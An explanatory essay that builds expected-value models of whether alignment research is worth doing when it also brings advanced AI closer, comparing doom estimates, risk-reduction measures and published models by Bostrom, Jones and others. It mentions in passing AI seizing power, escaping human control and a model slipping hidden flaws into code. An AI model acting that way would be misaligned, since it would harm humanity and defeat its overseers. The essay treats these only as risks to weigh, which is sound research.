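# When alignment research brings advanced AI closer: models of its net value

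## The question and the quantities it involves

Alignment research is work meant to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Many of the people who do it fear that AI far more capable than today's could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans, and they hope to make that less likely. But learning how to steer a system may also teach people how to build a stronger one, so a good alignment result may bring the dangerous AI sooner. The question is whether the world is better off when a team publishes a result that makes advanced AI slightly safer and brings it slightly closer.

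Whether the research is worth doing depends on how much safer it makes advanced AI, how much sooner it makes it arrive, and how likely a catastrophe was without the research. Someone who expects humanity to survive the arrival of advanced AI has little reason to mind if it comes three months early, but someone who is almost sure that it will kill everyone expects those three months to be taken from the life of every person alive. These two people can therefore disagree about whether the research should be done even if they agree about its effects.

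### Terms and a reference case

Capabilities research increases what AI systems can do. Teaching a model to finish a week-long programming job is capabilities research, while finding out whether the model slips hidden flaws into the program, and training it not to, is alignment research. Some research can serve both purposes. For example, interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, may help people both catch a deceitful model and build a more capable one.

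Arrival is the date when someone builds AI powerful enough to cause human extinction or permanent loss of control. If a company would have built it in June 2032 but instead builds it in March 2032, arrival moves three months earlier. The doom probability, p, is the chance of either outcome, given that such AI arrives.

Two more quantities describe the research. The risk reduction, δ, is how much the research lowers p. The time removed, τ, is how much earlier AI arrives because of the research. In the reference case, δ is 0.2 percentage points (0.002) and τ is three months (0.25 years).

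Years of life per person can serve as a common unit for comparing a change in risk with a stretch of time. The horizon, L, is the number of years of life per person at stake after arrival, which is 40 in the reference case. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses the same figure for the average remaining life of people now alive, which he gets by subtracting a median age of a little over 30 from a life expectancy at birth of roughly 73 and rounding. The last input is a quality weight, q, for how good a year after a survived arrival is compared with a year now. The reference case sets q at 1, which means the two are equally good.

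Nobody knows how the arrival of advanced AI will turn out, so the models use expected value. They multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a thousand lives has an expected value of one life. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is the world's population, about 8.3 billion, times 0.001. The figure is an average, since the work would save everybody in one case out of 1,000 and change nothing in the other 999. It also includes only the benefit of the work. If the work brought AI closer, the value of the lost time would have to be subtracted.

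### Percentage points and percent of the risk

Gowers's calculation works only if his 0.1% means 0.1 percentage points, so that a p of 10 percent falls to 9.9 percent. If it meant 0.1 percent of the risk, p would fall only to 9.99 percent, and the expected number of lives saved would drop to about 830,000. When p is 99 percent, the two readings give nearly the same result, because 0.1 percent of 99 percent is 0.099 percentage points.

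The reference case uses percentage points. A cut of 0.2 points removes 2 percent of the risk if p is 10 percent, but only about 0.2 percent of the risk if p is 99 percent. A project that removes 2 percent of the risk lowers p by 0.2 points if p starts at 10 percent, and by almost 2 points if it starts at 99 percent. Whether a project removes a fixed number of points or a fixed share of the risk depends on how the research works.

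### Who holds which estimate

The best-known very high estimates come from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses "anything remotely like current techniques" to build superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task (quoted in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). Yudkowsky has also given an unconditional estimate, telling a *New York Times* columnist that the columnist had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. Kraus thinks such confidence is premature because nobody yet knows how hard alignment will be, whether a misaligned system would succeed in seizing power, or how the world will change before superintelligence exists.

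AI researchers as a group give much lower numbers. A 2023 survey asked them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median of 1,321 answers was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk 2026). Respondents disagreed widely, with the middle 90 percent of answers running from 0 to 70 percent.

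The number does not seem to be an accident of wording or of who replied. The survey's organisers asked about outcomes of this kind in four ways, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports a median of 5 percent for three of them and 10 percent for the other. Researchers who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 percent. That makes it hard to attribute the number to worried people being more likely to respond, though these researchers' answers hardly reflect deep expertise either.

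Kauk put the same question to 241 large language models and got a median of 10 percent, with far less spread than among the researchers. The models' training data probably include the published surveys, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

Individual estimates of the probability of doom, commonly written "P(doom)", span almost the whole range of possible values. The estimates below come from three pieces published in the autumn of 2026: Scribner (2026), *Here's how AI could kill us all*; Klainerman (2026), *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*; and Harford (2026), *The problem with P(doom)*.

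| Who | Estimate | Event, and any condition or time limit | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | AI causes an existential catastrophe | Scribner |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | human extinction within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Klainerman |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | about 50% | human extinction, no time limit | Klainerman |
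| Elon Musk | around 20% | AI causes an existential catastrophe | Scribner |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome | Scribner |
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer | 10–20% | AI causes an existential catastrophe | Scribner |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | Harford |

Scribner notes that Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, offers no number but considers doom a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton says that anyone who puts a probability on doom is making a wild guess.

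These figures do not all measure p as defined above. An unconditional estimate is p multiplied by the chance that the dangerous AI arrives, so it can never be higher than p and may be much lower. If Hubinger thought there was a 50 percent chance of arrival within a decade, his estimate of 10 percent within that decade would mean 20 percent given arrival. A person could put p at 99 percent and still report an overall risk below 50 percent because they expected governments to ban the technology.

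Other estimates have explicit conditions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, given AI that outperforms humans at every task. Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence "without more robust alignment", according to a statement quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). His condition matters more here because it describes a world in which alignment research has fallen short. Using his warning as p for a world in which the research continues and may succeed would be a mistake.

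Two values of p, 10% and 99%, are enough to show how the verdict on the reference case can reverse. Ten percent is at the bottom of the ranges that Hinton and Amodei give, and is twice the survey's main median. Ninety-nine percent represents the view of Yudkowsky and Soares.

### A long argument and the three claims in it

People concerned about AI risk were sketching informal models of this trade-off by 2015. In 2018 MIRI acted on the worry by making most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them. By 2022 and 2023 people were debating particular lines of work, including training models from human feedback. *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, a 2023 forum post, complained that fear of speeding up AI was paralysing the people best placed to make it safe. Meanwhile, people had built formal models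 of related questions, several of them by economists weighing growth against the risk of extinction. In 2026 Bostrom added a model of the timing of superintelligence, in which waiting allows more progress on safety while people go on dying of ordinary causes. The same year, the writers Herd and cousin_it discussed the value of alignment research itself on a forum.

People in these debates often conflate three claims: that alignment research does some harm, that its net value is negative, and that something else would be better.

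People can easily accept that alignment research has a downside and still support it. Soares has asked interpretability researchers to keep their work closed where it could significantly advance capabilities, but said in the same statement that he still supports interpretability research. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* also grants that promising alignment work will have implications for capabilities, and concludes that researchers who avoid everything with such implications will avoid the work most likely to produce progress.

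Claiming that the net value is negative requires a view about how large the harm and the benefit are. Michael Nielsen comes close to this claim in *ASI existential risk* (2025), where he argues that much alignment work speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities while leaving the world as vulnerable as before to dangerous technologies. He thinks the central danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, such as the power to design a pandemic virus, and that guardrails on one system do little about this when others can remove them. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. If Nielsen is right about where the danger lies, δ is small even for excellent alignment work. A reader who thinks most of the danger comes from AI systems escaping human control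 could agree with him about the speed-up but would put δ higher.

A project can be well worth doing even if something else would be better. For example, the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman left mathematical research in 2026 to set up an institute for mathematical AI safety. Gowers reports that Tsimerman readily admits an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more for safety than better theory from mathematicians. He founded the institute anyway, because he thinks the problem needs everyone's help. But if a project has negative net value and the researchers are free to do nothing, then doing nothing is better.

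Researchers also have options between doing the research openly and not doing it. One commenter on *I Would Have Solved Alignment* considers an idea that anyone building advanced AI would eventually have to discover. The commenter sees it as a clear win for whoever finds the idea to keep thinking about it in private, then discuss it freely once somebody else has published it. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* counts secrecy as a drawback in its own right, since researchers who cannot talk to one another do worse alignment work. Someone involved in a former policy of caution at MIRI made a similar complaint, writing that "we didn't have enough evidence" for it and should have shared more.

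Expected-value models like those sketched here estimate only the net value of the research. They compare a world with the research to the same world without it, and assign the world without it a value of zero. An input's break-even point is the value at which the research has a net value of zero.

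## The basic model: percentage points of risk against months of time

Calculating the net value of a piece of alignment research requires a formula that includes both the probability of doom and the arrival date of advanced AI. The formulas below are new rather than taken from a published model, but their parts are standard. Philosophers and economists often value a risky event by counting the years before it, then adding the years after it multiplied by the chance of surviving.

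A lot depends on what happens to the three months that the research removes. People may lose those months entirely, or those who survive may get three extra months after arrival instead. If the months are lost, the algebra is shorter and p doesn't matter.

### If the value after arrival is fixed

Suppose AI will arrive in A years. If humanity survives the arrival, what follows is worth a fixed amount V, in years of ordinary life per person. If it does not, what follows is worth nothing. Without the research, the expected value per person is:

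A + (1 − p)V

The A years count in full because people live through them whatever happens next. V counts only with probability 1 − p, the chance of avoiding doom. The research brings arrival forward by τ and raises the chance of survival by δ:

(A − τ) + (1 − p + δ)V

Now subtract the value without the research from the value with it. Both contain A and (1 − p)V, which cancel:

**Net value = δV − τ**

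The term δV is the extra chance of survival multiplied by the value of survival, and τ is the time people lose because advanced AI arrives sooner. The probability of doom has dropped out, so an optimist and a pessimist who agree about V, δ and τ must also agree about the research. An extra 0.2 percentage points of survival chance is worth the same whether the probability of doom starts at 1 percent or 90 percent, and the loss is three months in both cases.

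The research is worth doing if V is larger than τ/δ, which is 0.25/0.002 = 125 years in the reference case. If V is only 40 years, each person gains 0.08 years from the research and loses 0.25, a net loss of 0.17 years, or about two months, at any value of p.

Fixing V at 40 years oddly implies that everyone who survives AI's arrival lives exactly 40 more years, whenever it arrives. If a safe AI came in March 2032 instead of June 2032, a person who would have died in June 2072 would die in March 2072, even though nothing about the AI would cause them to die three months earlier.

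Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) distinguishes two cases for civilisation as a whole. If advancing progress by a year also brings humanity's end forward by a year, humanity skips a year at today's quality of life without replacing it. The essay compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better: the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer. If the end falls on a fixed calendar date, humanity still skips that year but gains an extra one at the final, perhaps much higher, quality of life. Ordinary human lives are closer to the fixed-date case.

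### If each life has a fixed end date

Suppose, then, that the date of a person's ordinary death does not depend on when AI arrives. Someone who would have lived L years after the original arrival date will live L + τ years after the earlier one, provided that humanity survives. Each of those years is worth q ordinary years. Without the research, the expected value is:

A + (1 − p)qL

With the research, it is:

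(A − τ) + (1 − p + δ)q(L + τ)

Multiplying out the last bracket gives:

(A − τ) + (1 − p + δ)qL + (1 − p + δ)qτ

Subtracting the value without the research removes A and (1 − p)qL, leaving:

δqL − τ + (1 − p + δ)qτ

The last step is to collect the two terms that contain τ:

**Net value = δqL − τ[1 − (1 − p + δ)q]**

The first part, δqL, is the safety gain, which is the extra chance of survival times the value of the L years that survival secures. The rest is the loss from the speed-up. Inside the square brackets, the 1 stands for the ordinary year that people give up for each year of speed-up. In return they get a year after arrival, whose expected value is (1 − p + δ)q, the chance that they survive to live it times how good it is.

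When q is 1, the term in square brackets reduces to p − δ, so the net value is δL − τ(p − δ). Here p reappears because bringing AI forward also brings forward any catastrophe it causes, but doesn't change when people would die of ordinary causes. People therefore lose the three months only if the catastrophe happens.

The forum post *How would you estimate the value of delaying AGI by 1 day* calculates the same time term on its own. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The post multiplies a 10 percent chance of extinction by 10 billion people and one day, so a day's delay gains a billion days of life. At about 50 cents per day of life, a price derived from the charity evaluator GiveWell, the delay is worth around half a billion dollars. Bringing AGI a day closer would cost the same amount, before counting any safety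 benefit from the research.

### The reference case at 10 percent and at 99 percent

Take someone with 45 years left to live, five of them before arrival and 40 after it. If p is 10 percent, their expected remaining life without the research is 5 + 0.9 × 40 = 41 years. With the research it is 4.75 + 0.902 × 40.25, or about 41.056 years, a gain of about 0.056 years.

If p is 99 percent, the same person can expect 5 + 0.01 × 40 = 5.4 years without the research. With it they can expect 4.75 + 0.012 × 40.25 = 5.233 years, so they lose 0.167 years. Starting ten years before arrival instead of five would change the totals but neither of the differences, because A cancels out of them.

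The two parts of the formula are easier to compare in days:

| Per person | p = 10% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | +29 days | +29 days |
| Cost of lost time | −9 days | −90 days |
| Net value | +20 days | −61 days |
| Net value in years | +0.056 | −0.167 |

Over 8.3 billion people, this comes to a gain of about 460 million years of life at 10 percent and a loss of about 1.4 billion years at 99 percent.

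The safety gain is the same in both columns, since a 1-in-500 chance of another 40 years is worth 29 days, but the expected loss of time differs. At 10 percent risk, people will probably survive and get their three months back after advanced AI arrives, so the expected loss is only nine days. At 99 percent, the three months before arrival are among the last that anyone is likely to have. The 1.2 percent chance that something good replaces them is worth about one day, so the expected loss is about 90 of the 91 days.

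To find the break-even doom probability when q is 1, set the net value to zero and solve for p:

p = δ(1 + L/τ)

The reference case gives 0.002 × (1 + 160) = 0.322, so the research is worth doing if p is below about 32 percent. Irving's estimate of about 50 percent would be high enough to reject it, so rejecting it does not require being nearly certain of doom, as Yudkowsky and Soares are. At Hinton's 10 to 20 percent, the research would be worth doing if he meant the probability of doom given that advanced AI arrives.

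For a given p, the research breaks even when its safety gain is δ = τp/(L + τ). If p is 99 percent, that is about 0.61 percentage points, three times the gain in the reference case. If p is 10 percent, 0.06 points is enough. If the safety gain is instead fixed at 0.2 points, p determines how much time the research can remove before it stops being worthwhile. The limit is almost ten months when p is 10 percent and just under one month when p is 99 percent.

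### If life after arrival is better than life now

In the model so far, people live exactly as long and as well after a safe arrival as they would have without advanced AI. Many of the people building advanced AI expect substantial benefits, and the simplest way to represent these is a higher q.

With q = 2, a year after arrival is worth two years now, so the safety gain doubles from 0.08 to 0.16 years. At a p of 10 percent, the expected worth of each replacement year is 0.902 × 2 = 1.804 ordinary years, a net gain of 0.804 for each year given up. Three months of speed-up then adds 0.201 years, and the research is worth 0.361 years in total, or more than four months per person. At a p of 99 percent, each replacement year is worth only 0.024 ordinary years. The speed-up then loses 0.244 years, which still exceeds the safety gain, and the net value is −0.084 years.

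For any q, the break-even doom probability is:

p = 1 + δ + δL/τ − 1/q

Doubling q moves it from about 32 percent to about 82 percent.

Early arrival becomes a gain in itself when (1 − p + δ)q is greater than 1. With q = 2, that happens when p is below about 50 percent. At a p of 10 percent, a project that brought AI three months closer and did nothing for safety would gain 0.2 years per person. This makes the model awkward to use as a defense of alignment research in particular, because it would also justify pure capabilities research. Alignment research still does better because of its safety gain, but that gain no longer has to make up for the speed-up.

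Is 2 a reasonable value for q? *How would you estimate the value of delaying AGI by 1 day* suggests that doubling the average value of a life would take an extremely powerful and extremely aligned AI. Economic models offer another way to assess q. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) starts from the estimate that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption per person. He then considers different assumptions about how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable.

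If each doubling of consumption adds the same benefit (logarithmic utility), Jones's figures imply that q reaches 2 only when people consume about 400 times as much as they do today. If the benefit tails off faster, q may never reach 2. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, a standard choice in economics, utility rises from 6 today to a ceiling of 7, so even infinite wealth would give a q of only about 1.17. These figures cover only consumption, so they do not limit q in general. An end to chronic pain or dementia could improve a year of life in ways that more consumption could not. But a high q probably has to come from better health, or something else that money does not already buy, rather than from economic growth.

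### How published calculations differ

The best-known calculations of this kind are about whether to build advanced AI at all. Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People have 40 years left on average without it. He supposes that superintelligence could lead to medicine that holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if the chance of survival times 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent.

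In general, Bostrom's cut-off is one minus the ratio of the value of life without superintelligence to its value with a successful launch. If success brought only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. Jones has an economic rule of the same form. According to Markus Academy (2023), a summary of his talk at the Princeton seminar series, he would shut the AI down if the risk exceeded one minus the ratio of utilities in the two scenarios.

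In the reference case, with 40 years of equally good life on either path, this rule's cut-off is zero, so nobody should launch AI that carries any risk. Yet the alignment research in that case is worth doing at a risk of 10 percent. Both results can hold because a launch decision compares a world with AI to a world without it, while the alignment researcher assumes that somebody will build the AI anyway and can only change how safe it is and when it comes.

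With q = 2, launching is worthwhile only if p is below 50 percent, but the alignment research is worthwhile for p up to 82 percent. Someone who puts p at 70 percent could consistently believe that building advanced AI is a terrible mistake, that every month of delay is valuable, and that this project should go ahead even though it shortens the delay by three months.

Jones's main calculation is about how long to run an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. Jones says he made up the risk figures. With logarithmic utility, the best choice is to run the AI for the equivalent of 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the best choice is four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent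 instead of 1, the best choice is not to start, even with logarithmic utility. Jones (2025) later described the choice as a one-time gamble, in which the acceptable risk is again 33 percent with logarithmic utility but 2 percent or less for more cautious people.

Jones multiplies the chance of survival by the value of what follows, as the basic model does with (1 − p)V. But he lets all the growth and risk arrive at once, so there are no years before arrival for a speed-up to remove. His results help with V and q but not with τ.

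Bostrom's model of when to launch does include the time before arrival. He adds the expected years before launch to 1,400 years multiplied by the chance of still being alive at launch and by the chance that the launch goes well. If waiting does not make AI any safer, his formula implies that bringing an imminent launch forward by a short time τ changes expected life by about τ[35(1 − p) − 1], which is the time term of the basic model with 35 in place of q. The 35 is 1,400 divided by 40, because about one person in 40 dies of ordinary causes each year before the launch and misses out on 1,400 years. An earlier launch is therefore a gain unless p is above 97 percent. Lives of that length would also change the verdict on the reference case.

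Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), by contrast, gives no value to the time before arrival. Binder counts only the chance that humanity reaches a safe state with superintelligence, on the grounds that this state would be so valuable that any pleasure or suffering beforehand hardly matters. Waiting is still risky, because something else might wipe out humanity in the meantime. If that background risk is 0.1 percent a year and the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year, the best time to deploy under Binder's formula is when the AI risk has fallen to about 1 percent. In terms of the basic model, Binder makes V so large that δV far exceeds τ. Any alignment research with a positive δ would then be worth doing, even at a p of 99 percent.

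The choice of unit matters as much as any of these numbers. The forum post *Guys I might be an e/acc* (short for effective accelerationist, someone who wants AI to advance faster) counts deaths instead of years of life. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, and the post assumes that a safe AGI would prevent these deaths. The research in the reference case then prevents 15 million ordinary deaths by bringing AI three months closer, and another 16 million expected deaths by making it safer. The total is 31 million whether p is 10 percent or 99 percent, so changing p never reverses the verdict.

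A commenter objected that this approach gives no reason to prefer everyone dying in 100 years to everyone dying now. The author accepted the implication, but most people facing a fatal illness would give up something for another three months of life. Anyone who shares that preference needs a unit that counts the extra months.

The post is about a ten-year pause that lowers p from 10 to 5 percent. The author finds that the pause leads to 3.4 billion deaths instead of 3.2 billion, and is therefore weakly against it. Another commenter suspected that counting years of life would change the answer. It does with the reference case's inputs. Someone with 40 years left at the original arrival date can expect 36 years without the pause and 38.5 with it. But this calculation drops the author's assumption that safe AGI cures death, under which waiting would lose far more years of life. The disagreement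 is therefore partly about whether to count deaths or years of life, and partly about what safe AGI would bring.

### The assumptions behind the result

The basic model has a single arrival date, on which catastrophe either happens or doesn't. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) instead gives catastrophe a chance of happening each month. A 1 percent chance each month, for example, adds up to a risk of about 11 percent over a year. Gan separates the danger of having a powerful model, which grows with every month of use, from the danger of moving to a stronger one, which depends on how much stronger it is and not on how fast the move happens.

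The basic model represents only the danger of the step, not the months that people spend exposed to models they cannot fully trust. This omission would hardly matter if research moved the whole dangerous period three months earlier without changing its length. But research that shortened the period would reduce that exposure, so the speed-up would do some good that the basic model leaves out.

Treating doom as worth nothing may also seem too harsh, because p includes permanent loss of control as well as extinction, and Bostrom notes that it is far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. But when q is 1, the break-even point would stay at 32 percent even if life after doom were on average half as good as life now. The safety gain would halve, because survival would be worth less relative to doom, and the loss from doom coming early would halve too, so both parts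 of the formula would shrink in the same proportion.

The formula also has no discounting, so a year of life four decades from now counts as much as next year. Discounting would make the reference case look worse when q is 1, because the 40 years that the research helps to secure would lose a larger share of their value than the three months at risk, which come right at arrival.

The model also assumes that the lost time does not change the risk, whereas *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that an extra year of alignment work might reduce AI risk by about 1 percent. Finally, it assumes that δ is 0.2 points at both doom estimates, although some kinds of research might remove more points when the risk is higher.

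## How much risk the same research removes at different doom estimates

The basic model uses the same δ for the reference research at every p, but people who disagree about p may well disagree about δ too. A pessimist might think there is more danger for the research to remove, or so much danger that removing a little hardly helps. At a p of 99 percent, the research breaks even if it reduces risk by 0.61 points, so a pessimist who expects slightly more than three times the reduction the optimist expects will also want it done.

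Doctors have a similar problem when they apply a clinical trial's result to a patient whose risk differs from the participants'. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an Israeli study, which found that Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, by 3.2. Because myocarditis is rare, this added only about 27 cases per million people.

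A patient might already have a 1 percent risk of myocarditis, far above average. If the vaccine multiplies everyone's risk by the same number, this patient's risk rises to 3.2 percent. If the vaccine instead triggers myocarditis in the 27 people per million who are susceptible, the patient's risk rises to about 1.0027 percent. Both calculations fit the study, but the first adds about 800 times as much risk as the second. Huitfeldt and colleagues find the smaller figure much more realistic because it rests on a plausible account of how the vaccine does harm.

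### Four ways to state an improvement

The research could remove a fixed number of percentage points, as the basic model assumes, or a fixed share of p.

The research could also raise the odds of survival by a fixed percentage. If p is the chance of doom, these odds are (1 − p)/p. When p is 10 percent, the odds are 9 to 1, and raising them by a tenth makes them 9.9 to 1, which lifts the chance of survival from 90 to 90.8 percent. When p is 99 percent, the odds are 1 to 99, and raising them by a tenth makes them 1.1 to 99, which lifts the chance of survival from 1 to only about 1.1 percent.

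Finally, the research could cut the cumulative hazard, H, by a fixed percentage. Hazard is a way of measuring danger so that separate dangers can be added together. The chance of surviving a total hazard of H is e^(−H), so:

p = 1 − e^(−H)

If people face two independent dangers with hazards of 1 and 2, their chance of surviving both is e^(−1) × e^(−2) = e^(−3), so the total hazard is 3. For small risks, H is nearly the same as p. For example, H is 0.105 when p is 10 percent. But H has no upper limit, and it rises to 1.39 when p is 75 percent and 4.61 when p is 99 percent.

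The table shows how many percentage points of risk a 10 percent improvement removes under each of the last three assumptions. The middle column uses the risk that Gan assumes for AI development at full speed.

| A 10 percent improvement in | p = 10% | p = 75% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of p | 1.00 | 7.50 | 9.90 |
| Odds of survival | 0.83 | 1.83 | 0.10 |
| Cumulative hazard | 0.95 | 3.72 | 0.58 |

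It hardly matters which of these is right if the probability of doom is low, but at 99 percent the largest estimate of the risk removed is a hundred times the smallest.

Removing a fraction k of the risk lowers p by kp, which grows with p. Raising the odds of survival by a small fraction k lowers p by about kp(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50 percent and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 100 percent. Cutting the hazard H by a small fraction k lowers p by about kH(1 − p). For a 10 percent cut, the reduction is largest when p is around 65 percent.

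The hazard figures fall at high p because a higher p has two opposing effects. Someone at 99 percent sees 44 times as much hazard as someone at 10 percent, so a 10 percent cut removes 44 times as much of it. But Gan shows that a small reduction in hazard raises the chance of survival only by that reduction times e^(−H), which is the chance of surviving everything else. That chance is 90 percent for the optimist but only 1 percent for the pessimist, because another danger would probably kill the pessimist even if one were removed.

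### What this does to the verdict

When q is 1, the basic model's net value is δL − τ(p − δ). If p is 10 percent, a 10 percent improvement that brings advanced AI three months closer has a net value of between 112 and 138 days per person, depending on how much risk the research is assumed to remove. If p is 99 percent, that assumption determines whether the net value is positive or negative.

A 10 percent improvement is also much bigger than the one in the reference case, where the research removes 0.2 percentage points of risk at a p of 10 percent. That is a 2 percent cut in the risk, a rise of about 2.3 percent in the odds of survival, or a cut of about 2.1 percent in the hazard. The last two columns apply these percentages at a p of 99 percent to estimate how much risk the same research would remove in a pessimist's world.

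| What stays the same across p | Points removed by a 10% improvement, p = 99% | Net value per person | Points removed by the reference research, p = 99% | Net value per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of p | 9.90 | +3.7 years | 1.98 | +200 days |
| Cumulative hazard | 0.58 | −4 days | 0.10 | −75 days |
| Odds of survival | 0.10 | −76 days | 0.02 | −87 days |

At a doom estimate of 99 percent, the reference research loses 61 days per person if it lowers the probability of doom by a fixed 0.2 percentage points. It loses more if it instead lowers the hazard or the odds by a constant percentage. It is clearly worthwhile only if it lowers the probability itself by a constant percentage.

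In that case p stops mattering to the verdict. Substituting kp for δ in the formula gives:

Net value = p[kL − τ(1 − k)]

A higher doom estimate p makes the research's gain or loss larger but doesn't change whether it is a gain or a loss. The research breaks even when k, the fraction of the risk it removes, equals τ/(L + τ), which in the reference case is 1/161, or about 0.62 percent. An optimist and a pessimist who agree that a project removes 2 percent of the risk and brings advanced AI three months closer should therefore both support it, the pessimist more strongly.

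To break even, research must raise the odds of survival by τ/(L(1 − p)), which is 0.7 percent when p is 10 percent and 62.5 percent when p is 99 percent. Over the same range, the necessary cut in hazard rises from about 0.7 percent to 10.4 percent, so a 10 percent cut is not quite enough to break even when p is 99 percent.

### One hard problem or many ways to fail

The right assumption depends on why p is high. Likewise, Huitfeldt and colleagues argue that in medicine, a measure of a treatment's effect carries over from one group of patients to another only if something about how the treatment works keeps that measure constant.

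Their example of a constant share is penicillin, which prevents rheumatic fever in people with strep throat. Suppose it works whenever the patient has a susceptible strain. The fraction of cases it prevents then depends on how common those strains are. If they are equally common among high-risk and low-risk patients, and the drug never causes the fever, it removes the same share of the risk in both groups.

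Suppose doom depends on one hard problem, such as how to make a system keep its intended goals once it is smarter than its developers, and that solving it is enough for survival. If a project has a 10 percent chance of solving the problem in cases where nobody else would have, it reduces the probability of doom by a tenth, which is 9.9 percentage points for someone who puts that probability at 99 percent. Someone who is pessimistic for this reason can therefore hope for a large reduction in risk from research.

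But the share of the risk that the research removes is unlikely to be 10 percent for everybody. Someone who puts p at 99 percent because the problem looks almost impossible should also doubt that this project will solve it. An optimist who thinks the problem is fairly easy might give the same project a much better chance. The share would then fall as p rises, and the pessimist could again judge the project's net value to be negative.

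The comparison with penicillin also has a limit. Huitfeldt and colleagues do not extend their argument to death from any cause, because a treatment rarely prevents deaths unrelated to the disease it treats. Penicillin can prevent rheumatic fever in a patient who then dies in a car crash. If advanced AI can go wrong in many unrelated ways, doom is more like death from any cause than like rheumatic fever.

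Soares has argued that humanity survives only if many things go right. Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The organisation building the AI must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one while under pressure to hurry, and it must keep the technology from leaking. Governments must not wreck the attempt. A brilliant result about what goes on inside neural networks might help researchers notice lethal problems in time without helping to prevent a leak.

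The same project can remove much less risk when more problems have to be solved. Suppose p, the probability of doom, is 99 percent, and the danger consists of equally hard, independent problems, any of which is fatal if it remains unsolved. A project reduces the chance that one of them remains unsolved by a tenth. If there is only one problem, p falls by 9.9 points. If there are two, each has a 90 percent chance of remaining unsolved, so the chance of survival is 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent. The project lowers one of those 90 percent chances to 81 percent, which raises the chance of survival to 19 percent of 10 percent, or 1.9 percent, so p falls by 0.9 points.

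| Number of problems | Points removed at p = 99% | Worth three months? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | yes |
| 2 | 0.9 | yes |
| 3 | 0.36 | no |
| 10 | 0.06 | no |

So the verdict on this project changes somewhere between two problems and three. Even completely solving one of ten problems would fall slightly short of the break-even of 0.61 points. Each of the ten accounts for a tenth of the hazard, so solving one has the same effect as the 10 percent hazard cut above, which is 0.58 points.

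The ten-problem case assumes the pessimist sees the same number of problems as the optimist but thinks each is harder. A pessimist could instead think there are more problems. An optimist who puts p at 10 percent and counts ten problems gives each about a 1 percent chance of causing doom. It would take about 440 problems of that size to bring p to 99 percent, and solving one of them would lower p by only 0.01 percentage points, compared with almost a full point for the optimist.

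Soares accepts that these problems are connected, mostly through humanity's general competence, and that this makes survival more likely than multiplying the separate chances would suggest. But the connection doesn't necessarily make solving one of them worth more. Suppose two problems each have a 90 percent chance of remaining unsolved. If they are independent, solving one raises the chance of survival from 1 percent to 10 percent. If humanity always solves both or neither, the chance of survival is already 10 percent, and solving one changes nothing. In that case, improving the odds would require raising the competence that decides both, which is hard to do with a technical paper.

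Much of Soares's remaining hope comes from the chance that he is wrong, either about that competence or about the whole picture. For example, suppose someone is 98 percent sure of a view on which doom is certain, and gives doom a 50 percent chance if that view is wrong. Their p is then 99 percent. Research that can help only if the view is wrong would have to cut the risk in that case from 50 percent to about 19 percent to make up for three lost months, which is a very large reduction for one project.

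### What people have assumed

People who put numbers on the value of alignment research have used all four forms, often without discussing the choice.

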